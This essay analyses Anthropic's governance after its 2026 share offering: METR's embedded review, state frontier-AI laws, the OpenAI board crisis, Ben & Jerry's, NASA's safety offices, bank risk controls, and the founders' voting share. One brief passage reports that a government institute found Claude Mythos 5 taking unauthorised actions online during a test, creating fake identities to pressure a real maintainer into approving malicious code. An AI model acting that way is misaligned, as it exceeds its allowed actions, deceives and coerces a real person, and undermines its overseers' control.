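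Counting published mistakes can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year and finds 80% of them, while another has 40 and finds 10%. If both report everything they find, the public hears about eight incidents at the first company and four at the second. Anthropic's long list of incidents therefore doesn't prove that it is more careless than its rivals, and its defenders can fairly cite the list as a sign that the company looks for its mistakes.

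On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. That is an improvement on the terms of the October review. Amodei had promised such access in September and compared it to the banking supervisors who work inside banks.

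Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison completely in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

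None of this stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in October and November. METR also disclosed that one member of the team studying the company's research had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. But conflicts of interest can influence which questions people ask as well as how they answer them, and METR's staff largely share the founders' belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They are more likely to catch an error in a risk estimate than to question whether Anthropic should be building such models at all.

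Gyges's other objection, that METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it, is harder to answer. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. If the founders became less willing to hear bad news, they could end the arrangement when it was most needed.

An outside review might have made the scrutiny less dependent on the founders. The trustees have been able to request one for any risk report since April 2026, but Mowshowitz observed that they had not yet done so for the August report.

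### Outsiders with legal powers

Gyges concludes that real oversight has to come from government, because a company cannot opt out of it. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see what METR saw. Congress can keep evidence confidential, so a subpoena could address McCandlish's worry about helping rivals, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

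American states have acted sooner than Congress. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties that three state laws place on large developers of frontier AI.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
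| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Anthropic will not be able to cancel these duties by amending its own policy. The duties make it harder for a company to keep a problem secret, but none of those in the table gives an official the power to hold back a model, so they are not a formal check on a release.

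Legal reporting requirements might not have helped much with the incidents of 2026. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and a false tip that ended up in spam would probably fall outside it. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If a company takes seven weeks to notice something and one week to report it, a deadline can shorten only the last week. The requirement may even discourage a company from looking, since the company has no duty to report what it has not found.

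Illinois's audits could reduce that problem if the auditors examine how hard a company looks for problems. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. Auditors also need to understand the models, and many people with that knowledge already work for AI companies or have friends who do. A law requiring auditors to be financially independent of the company would not quickly increase the number of experts without these ties.

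The penalties are small for a company of Anthropic's size. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic earned in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that the company had hidden an incident would hurt it far more, so disclosure matters more than the fines.

Government bodies can also make mistakes. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Bot Mutiny, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found behaviour that the public needed to know about, but it had deliberately given the model internet access with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off.

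Companies also help write the laws that bind them. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, when supporting regulation was politically risky. In 2026, however, the company gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced state rules. A single federal law could be simpler and stricter than three state laws, but overriding the states before Congress passes one would remove legal duties that Anthropic's founders cannot rewrite.

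## What happened in other organisations

Nobody has yet seen Anthropic's trust overrule its founders, so evidence of how such checks work in a conflict has to come from other organisations. OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's both gave independent directors power over the people who ran the business, and both arrangements broke down in public. NASA relied for decades on a safety culture that its managers sincerely believed in. American banks gave their risk managers very different amounts of power before the 2008 financial crisis, so two economists were able to compare how the banks fared.

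### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began as a charity. In 2019 it created a company that outsiders could invest in, but the charity's directors, who chose their own successors, kept full control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that these directors had no duty to make money for the investors, whom OpenAI advised to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation". On paper, this was a stronger check than Anthropic's. Dario Amodei knew the arrangement well, since according to TIME he had written most of OpenAI's charter before he left.

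On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors told Sam Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the company, had learned of the decision only moments earlier. Within days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, while other investors campaigned for Altman's return.

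By November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days before. On November 22 the directors gave in and Altman returned. Of the four who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

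No court had found that the directors lacked the right to dismiss him. Their power failed because most of what they controlled could walk out of the door. Suppose they thought the company was worth *M* to their mission under a careful new chief executive and *m* under Altman, in each case with a full staff. If a fraction *f* of the staff leaves, holding firm is better only when

(1 − *f*)*M* > *m*.

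Of OpenAI's 770 people, 700 were ready to leave, so the fraction who would have stayed, 1 − *f*, was one-eleventh. The directors would have had to believe that OpenAI was more than eleven times as valuable without Altman as with him.

The directors could also have held firm if they thought that OpenAI under Altman would do more harm than good. When an executive told them that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it might be consistent with the mission. But the company's staff would then have done much the same work at Microsoft, where the charity had no say.

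It is unclear whether safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. Fried and Reiter think it played some part, because several directors reportedly worried that he was commercialising products too quickly. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. If the review was right, the episode is weak evidence about whether a board can enforce caution, though it is still the best example of what can happen when a board dismisses a popular chief executive.

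Several of the people at OpenAI who worried most about safety left afterwards. Two safety leaders resigned in May 2024, including Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic later that month. His complaint fits Amodei's view that a safety team can do little under leaders who do not share its worries. Sutskever and Murati eventually founded companies that could compete with OpenAI. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had probably made OpenAI less safe by trying to make it safer. He may be right, but some of these people might have left anyway, since Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities.

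During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, partly because even the directors the trust elects have duties to stockholders, so they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. This may reassure investors, but it should worry anyone who relies on the trust to stop the founders even at great expense. But Israel may have understated the directors' freedom. Fried and Reiter point out that a director of a public benefit corporation who makes an informed decision, with no personal interest in it, is very unlikely to lose in court for putting the mission ahead of profit.

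Anthropic's directors would face the same practical problem as OpenAI's, because Anthropic's employees could also easily find jobs elsewhere. Giving Amazon and Google shares without votes does little to solve this problem, because Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal either and got its influence from being able to hire all of OpenAI's employees.

The biggest difference may be how the staff would respond. If a convincing safety reason for the dismissal persuaded half of Anthropic's employees to stay, the factor of eleven would fall to two. The trust's directors would therefore need to explain their decision quickly and in detail, which OpenAI's board did not do.

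Public officials later preserved the charity's control over OpenAI, a check that the charity's directors had been unable to use. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have left the charity as a large shareholder without control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve such a change, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with them. The attorneys general also insisted that a safety committee at the charity have the power to halt releases.

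Anthropic's trust is a *noncharitable purpose trust*, which serves a stated purpose without being a charity, so it does not give attorneys general the power they had over OpenAI. Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will or resources to supervise OpenAI closely, but refusing a single restructuring takes much less effort than continuous supervision.

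### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have taken investors' money and then let people the investors did not choose override the investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic, and Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies agreed on an eleven-seat board, with nine seats for independent directors who elected one another. The board was to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

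For two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. The independent directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but didn't. The arrangement may have prevented a good deal of harm in those years without the public hearing about it.

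In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in what the company called the Occupied Palestinian Territory. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. But the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement promising to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

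Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever shares in response. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short time, though it had also just published disappointing results. The directors had tried to end the Israeli partner's licence. He sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream there.

The board of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for the board's independent directors and counted years already served. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. Mittal and her former colleagues have asked a court to let them challenge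 the changes.

Most critics of mission boards expect them to do too little because investors, founders and employees all want profit. Fried and Reiter add that directors who answer to nobody may instead do too much, harming both their own cause and the investors. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the parent company instead, arguing that a parent with different motives and unchecked power can mistreat a subsidiary with a social mission. Both readings fit the facts, since the directors provoked the fight and the owner had enough power to win it. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that his paper with Reiter covers.

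Two failures among three companies are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its public breakdown, OpenAI's lasted nearly five, and Anthropic's trust has existed for about three and a half. That makes two breakdowns in roughly 29 company-years, or about 7% a year, but with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

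At Ben & Jerry's, the chief executive answered to the owner and could alter the board's announcement. Anthropic has an advantage here, because the directors chosen by its trust can dismiss the chief executive if they have a majority. But Ben & Jerry's board could veto some uses of the brand directly, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors.

Ben & Jerry's agreement gave one side responsibility for the mission and the other responsibility for operations. This was little help once they disagreed about whether a licence was a matter of mission or of business. Anthropic has the same problem with boundaries, because a release involves both.

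Both bodies also choose their own successors, so their priorities can drift. The first independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had been quiet members of its old board, and few people in 2000 would have predicted a fight over Israel two decades later. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes such drift easier to correct but also makes a strict trustee as easy to replace as a distracted one.

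Fried and Reiter think Anthropic handled the risk better than the other two because a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trust. They expected fear of this "kill switch" to keep trustees from acting unreasonably, and thought investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger. But investors might not believe humanity was in danger, even if the trustees did. The analysis also dates from May 2026, before the founders received the Class F share, which may have made the trust depend less on investors and more on the founders.

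### NASA's safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

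NASA's managers told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the investigators found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without good evidence, and had stayed silent about foam strikes that earlier flights had survived. The managers need not have been lying, because people can sincerely believe in their organisation's safety culture and be wrong about how it works.

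Others had warned NASA about its lack of independent safety staff for decades.

| Year | Who raised the problem | What they found or wanted | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Congress, after the Apollo 1 fire | Separate safety offices and an independent advisory panel | Set up the offices, but tied their funding to the programmes they oversaw |
| 1986 | The Rogers Commission, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger | A safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes | Created a headquarters office without direct authority |
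| 1990 | The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress | Safety offices got most of their money from activities they oversaw | Did not centralise the funding |
| 1999 | A team that NASA itself appointed | Safety staff lacked independence, and managers used past success to justify more risk | Formed another team to plan improvements |

Past success is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Columbia completed 27 missions before it was lost on its 28th. If each mission had carried a 2% chance of losing the shuttle, Columbia would still have had about a 58% chance of surviving the first 27. A long run of harmless releases at an AI company is even weaker evidence of safety, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

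In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety group should hold one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others, so that no shuttle could fly without the group's consent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that an independent safety group needed the authority to stop launch preparations, though it did not think the proposal was a perfect solution. It also called for an independent technical authority to control engineering requirements and any waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted for FlightGlobal.

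The advisory panel that Congress created in 1967 was technically independent, but it could only advise, and that had not been enough. In 1996 it reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company and found no unacceptable risk. After several close calls, the 1999 team warned about the quality of safety work. Outsiders can miss a slow decline too, especially when the people they depend on for information haven't noticed it.

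After the accident, NASA created some independent engineering capacity and flew the shuttle Discovery in July 2005. According to BTW Media, a separate task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations required before the flight. Discovery then shed a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it. From July 2005 until their retirement in 2011, the shuttles made 22 flights without losing another crew. If the reforms had achieved nothing and each flight had carried a 2% risk of losing the crew, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 64%, so the record cannot show how much the reforms helped.

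Anthropic resembles NASA before 2003 in that its safety teams seem to report to the people whose decisions they examine. Its Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a risk report, which is more authority than NASA's safety chief had. But the officer, Sam McCandlish, is a founder, so he is not an independent check.

NASA and Anthropic differ in how they would learn from a disaster. After losing Challenger, NASA agreed on procedures for an outside investigation, and the Columbia board was in place within two hours of losing contact with the shuttle. The board examined more than 30,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's outside reviewers see what the company agrees to show them. NASA could also correct its mistakes after a terrible but limited accident, while Anthropic's founders worry about accidents that nobody could correct.

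### Banks before and after 2008

After a single disaster, whatever preceded it looks like the cause, so comparing many organisations is a better test. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, Journal of Finance, 2013) compares 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The researchers searched annual reports and other filings for signs that a bank took its risk managers seriously. They combined six of these signs into a yearly index from 1994 to 2009.

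| Part of the index | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
| That officer ranks as an executive | 40% |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 44% |

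The weights came from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of the six measures that best captures how they vary together, so the researchers didn't have to decide which measures mattered most.

The main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, which is a typical difference between banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk.

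The study also compared each bank with itself in other years, over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. The same rise in the index was associated with 13% lower tail risk, enough to reduce an average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%. That is a useful improvement, but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

The risk managers may not have caused the lower risk, because a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk managers well. Comparing a bank with itself over time accounts for any culture that stays the same, but not for a change in attitude that makes a bank cut its risks and strengthen its controls at once.

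To get around this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what other banks of similar size had done between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. A bank whose peers had strengthened their controls tended to have stronger controls itself in later years. The part of a bank's index predicted by its peers' behaviour was therefore less likely to reflect a change in its own attitude to risk. Banks with a higher predicted part also had lower tail risk. This supports a causal effect as long as the peers' behaviour was not linked to a bank's later risk in some other way. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly true and hard to separate.

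Banks with strong controls at first seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link disappeared after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the largest banks. It is therefore unclear whether risk managers kept their banks out of the investments that did the most damage.

The study is better evidence for giving Anthropic's risk staff more status than for a formal check. The index covers rank, pay and committee meetings, but not whether anybody could veto a deal. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one cannot explain why some did better. A founder like McCandlish would probably score well for importance without being independent. Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk, which has no AI researcher, would score worse on an equivalent test of experience.

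The banks' losses also fell largely on their own shareholders, and the study measured them that way. Better risk managers could protect Anthropic's investors from scandals and lawsuits without doing much to prevent harm to people who own no shares. Banks with a higher index had better share returns during the crisis but not outside it, which suggests that even their shareholders did not value strong controls in ordinary years. Investors may therefore not ask for caution until it is too late to help much.

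### Leaders who stay

The bank study also found that banks whose chief executives had been in the job longer tended to have weaker risk controls, and that banks with more independent directors tended to have stronger ones. This is relevant to whether careful organisations stay careful under leaders who are hard to replace. The findings are correlations, and a bank that has avoided trouble may keep both its chief executive and its weak controls. But they don't support the idea that long-serving leaders make a separate risk function unnecessary.

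Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls in the following decade than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster. The scare should have changed their leaders' minds, but it seems to have made little difference to how the banks organised themselves. Anthropic's founders, unusually, worried about disaster from the beginning, so they may respond better to a near miss than bankers who had never expected one.

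Founders with special voting shares are especially hard to replace, and Ben & Jerry's was once such a company. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in 1978 and kept control through a second class of shares when it first sold stock to the public in 1984. Fried and Reiter explain that founders in this position will spend money on a cause if they value it more than their own share of the lost profit. If an act costs the company *C*, the founder owns a fraction *s* of it, and the cause is worth *B* to the founder, then the founder will act when

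*B* > *sC*.

Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.4% of the company, so a delay that costs it $1 billion costs each of them about $14 million. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, as pledged, the same delay will cost each of them under $3 million, while their joint vote stays the same. As their holdings shrink, founders therefore lose less money when the company is cautious, or when it does anything else they want, including continuing to compete at a loss to shareholders.

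Cohen and Greenfield used their control to pay higher wages and oppose growth hormones in milk, among other causes. But the company eventually began to perform poorly, and by 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak. Unilever bought it the next year. The founders kept their convictions for decades after they lost control. Greenfield quit during the later public dispute with Unilever over the brand's political activism, Gioino reports, but by then he had no vote that could settle it.

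## What happens if the founders disagree, leave or sell

Anthropic's founders could also lose their votes without changing their beliefs. They hold their joint vote through the Founder LLC, whose rules cover disagreements, departures and successors. If the founders' conviction is the safeguard, it lasts only while these seven people stay and broadly agree, or choose good replacements.

### How seven people cast one vote

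A majority of the LLC's members decides how the Class F share votes, so any four of the seven founders control it. If they cannot form a majority, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, the total in favour is

0.6 × 49.9% + 0.6 × 50.1% = 60%.

If the founders are divided, the result is the same as if the Class F share did not exist. The Class A shareholders decide, and the founders have about 15% of the Class A votes.

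Seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no. They can fail to reach a majority only if somebody abstains or they split between three or more options, such as rival candidates for the board. Deadlock is easier to reach if founders leave. The table covers the case where nobody replaces them.

| Founders in the LLC | Votes that control the Class F share | Can they tie? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
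| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 2 or fewer | None, once 90 days have passed | Not applicable |

With three founders left, two people could decide any general shareholder vote at a company that was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering.

The rule for deadlocks gives the founders a reason to compromise, but it does not favour caution. In a group of six, three founders who wanted an expensive safety measure could stop the other three from voting it down. The investors would then decide, and they would often side with the founders who wanted to save money.

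### Four founders against three

In a hypothetical disagreement, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Chris Olah want to delay a new model by three months, while Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish want to release it now. This split is based on the founders' jobs, not on guesses about their opinions.

The four have a majority in the LLC but no shareholder vote in which to use it. Popular AI explains that shareholders elect directors, directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to deploy Claude. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports, and in this case both belong to the minority, so the model could go on sale the next day.

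| Question | Can the four settle it through the LLC? |
|---|---|
| When to release the model | No: management decides, and the board can overrule it |
| Whether to dismiss the chief executive | No: the board decides |
| Who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control | Yes, at an election of directors |
| Who fills the trust's four seats | No |
| Whether to approve a merger or charter change that needs a general vote | They can block it, but passing it may need other approvals too |

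The four could use the next election to keep Daniela Amodei on the board and replace Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. They would then have three of the seven directors and would still need the vote of one of the trust's directors to order a delay. Companies usually hold board elections once a year, and by the next one customers might have been using the model for months. The four could also pass a shareholder resolution to ask for a delay, but such resolutions are usually advisory.

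The threat of an election might work faster than an election. A chief executive who knows that four of his co-founders are ready to take him off the board has a strong reason to negotiate. But the LLC is controlled by a majority of its members, whatever their view, so four founders in a hurry could use the same threat against a cautious director.

Resigning in protest could make things worse. If two of the four cautious founders left the LLC without being replaced, the three who wanted to release the model would have a majority of the remaining five. A founder's resignation may embarrass the company, as a safety researcher's can, but the founder also loses a vote, which the researcher didn't have. Staying may therefore be the more careful choice for a founder who is outvoted or ignored.

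### Leaving the LLC

Founders can lose their place without a disagreement, by dying, retiring or parting with too many shares. They are unlikely to part with too many by accident, since they can give away 98% of their shares and keep their voting power, so they seem to need only about 2%. For a founder with 240 million shares, that is 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. If all seven went down to that level, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

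Delaware law lets the members of an LLC set most of its internal rules by private agreement, so the founders could write their own rules for expelling a member. If a bare majority could expel a colleague and also decide what counted as good cause, four founders could remove the other three and vote without opposition. If the board had to agree, the trust's directors would gain some power over who controls the founders' share. Expulsion should be hard, because the founder the others find most annoying may be the one who is right about a danger. It should still be possible, since a founder might commit a crime or become unable to make decisions.

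### Successors nobody can name

According to Dina, the prospectus lets the founders name successors in ranked order and keep the names confidential, so their places do not have to lapse. The ranking gives a founder a fallback if the first choice dies, declines or falls out of favour.

Keeping successors' names secret has some advantages, since colleagues would flatter a person known to be next in line for a seventh of the controlling vote, and investors or governments would pressure them. But it also prevents outsiders from assessing the successors. The public can at least compare Amodei's promises with his ten years of work on AI risk, whereas a successor might have no public record on the subject.

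Suppose all seven founders eventually hand over, and each has a 70% chance of choosing a successor who is equally committed to safety. There would then be about an 87% chance that most of the successors were committed. If the successors later chose their own replacements, with committed people again having a 70% chance of choosing someone committed and the others having none, that figure would fall to about 48%. The founders may do better than 70%, since they would choose from people they have worked with for years. But they might also all choose from the same small group of colleagues and make the same mistakes.

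Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's, told Fortune (2026) that anyone designing a company's governance should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". He was talking about OpenAI, but his advice also weakens any defense of Anthropic's arrangement that relies on the character of the seven people now in charge. They can transfer their votes by signing a document, but that does not ensure that their successors will share the convictions that led them to leave OpenAI.

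### Ben Mann

Ben Mann shares those reasons but is already outside the group. Anthropic often calls him a co-founder, though he has no vote in the LLC. He helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with the others, and now runs Anthropic's Labs team with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina. The reported comments don't explain why he has no vote.

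Anthropic has for years been inconsistent about whether it calls Ben Mann a co-founder. Dario Amodei said at an event in 2024 that the company had seven co-founders, and seven appeared in the recorded co-founder conversation it published that December. Yet on October 14, 2026, twelve days before it filed the prospectus, the company called him "cofounder Ben Mann". This history makes a sudden demotion less likely. The company may have had an inner group of seven all along.

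Mann's absence from the LLC has one practical advantage, since an eighth member would have made a 4–4 tie possible from the first day. But it also shows that membership depends on a legal list rather than on conviction, or even on having been there at the start. The prospectus describes only the position when the offering closed, so a founder might still have named Mann as a successor without the public knowing.

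### When the Class F share ends

Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the number of founders in the LLC, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. The delay prevents a sudden change of control if an accident kills several founders at once. The share could outlast every founder if successors count towards the three, but if only the original seven count, it will eventually disappear as they leave or die. Supporters of founder control should prefer to count only the original seven, because their case depends on what these seven people believe.

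Without the share, the Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust would keep its four seats, since its Class T stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but that may be too simple. If the employees can still challenge the trust's choice for the designated seat, investors and employees would together control up to four seats, as the founders and employees can today. The trust could then face investors who want higher profits and employees who own shares.

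The prospectus sets out new terms for directors for when investors have more influence. According to KSL, once the Class F share is gone, the board splits into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. This is called a *staggered* board because only one group faces election each year. Seven directors would presumably split into groups of two, two and three, so no single election could replace a majority.

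Many companies once used staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers. A buyer who acquires most of the votes in an ordinary company can replace all the directors at the next annual meeting, but with a staggered board the buyer must win at least two elections in a row. The obstacle would be greater at Anthropic, because a buyer could win all three of the investors' seats and still face four directors from the trust. Anthropic needs this defence only after the founders have gone, because nobody can take over the company without them while they control the general vote.

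Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards in this century. Electing every director each year makes a board quicker to respond to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Staggered terms protect directors from shareholders, whichever of them is being reckless. They should still restrain investors more than trustees, as long as the trust keeps its power to remove its own directors early.

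Without the Class F share, the founders could protect the trust only with their Class A votes, which are just about enough to block its removal if the 85% threshold still applies. If they gave away 80% of their shares and the votes went too, they would keep about 3% of the votes, and the trust would depend on other shareholders to block its removal.

### Twenty billion dollars each

The share offering also gave the founders more to lose and made it easier for them to leave. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their combined stock at about $99 billion, using the last private share price. At the offer price of $83 it was worth $139 billion, according to Varghese, in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*

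Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledges at $112 billion. Their value had risen by more than $30 billion in under a month without anyone pledging more shares, and it could fall just as quickly.

The founders' pledges are not binding. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves their timing, amounts and recipients undecided. A founder could keep every share for thirty years without breaking the pledge, or withdraw it at any time. Until they transfer their shares, each founder still has about $20 billion invested in the company, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper.

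Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledge, because the company has already put 846.8 million shares into it, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. The founders could do something similar with their own shares, for example by giving them irrevocably to a charity. A large gift of this kind would be much better evidence of their intentions than the pledge. They may have good reasons to wait, since giving away tens of billions of dollars well is difficult and they have had listed shares for only a few weeks.

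Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering. These were less than 2% of what they owned and brought in nearly $2 billion, or roughly $280 million each before tax if they sold equal amounts. Selling so little suggests that they were in no hurry to cash out. But $280 million is enough for any of them to resign over a decision they cannot accept, or to leave a job they no longer enjoy.

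A founder can honor the pledge and still keep the 2% that seems to preserve their vote. A founder with 240 million shares could give away 80% of them, sell another $3.6 billion worth and remain in the LLC. The share requirement is therefore unlikely to break up the group, whether founders donate their shares or sell them. The founders' equal treatment also removes a common cause of quarrels. Their stakes are nearly equal, and *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays them under a philosophy of internal pay parity.

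### Six years without a departure

The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and some of them met more than a decade ago, according to the Reuters story on the Founder LLC. Few founding groups of this size last so long, especially through rapid growth and a public fight with the US government. If they were likely to fall out over small things, they probably would have done so by now.

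The record is encouraging but short. All seven founders have stayed for nearly six years, which makes about 41 founder-years without a departure. A common rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Each founder's chance of leaving is therefore probably below about 7% a year, and it could be lower.

| Each founder's chance of leaving in a year | Chance that at least one leaves within five years | Average time until fewer than three remain |
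|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | About 55 years |
| 7% | 92% | About 16 years |

The longer estimate is too high, because people become more likely to retire or die as they age. Still, the founders' control could easily last for decades, while the rules on departures will probably be used much sooner.

Both rows are based on the assumption that the founders would leave independently, but they left OpenAI as a group, over a disagreement about how its leaders were running it. A dispute serious enough to make one of them leave Anthropic might make several leave, and five departures at once would start the 90-day clock. The past six years may also be a poor guide because, until November 2026, none of the seven could sell shares on a public market or had to vote with the others on who controlled a listed company.

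Anthropic issued the Class F share only when the offering closed on November 20. No founder has left since then and no successor has taken a seat, so the rules are untested. The first test may be a retirement rather than a quarrel, because the other six founders could tie if nobody filled the empty seat.
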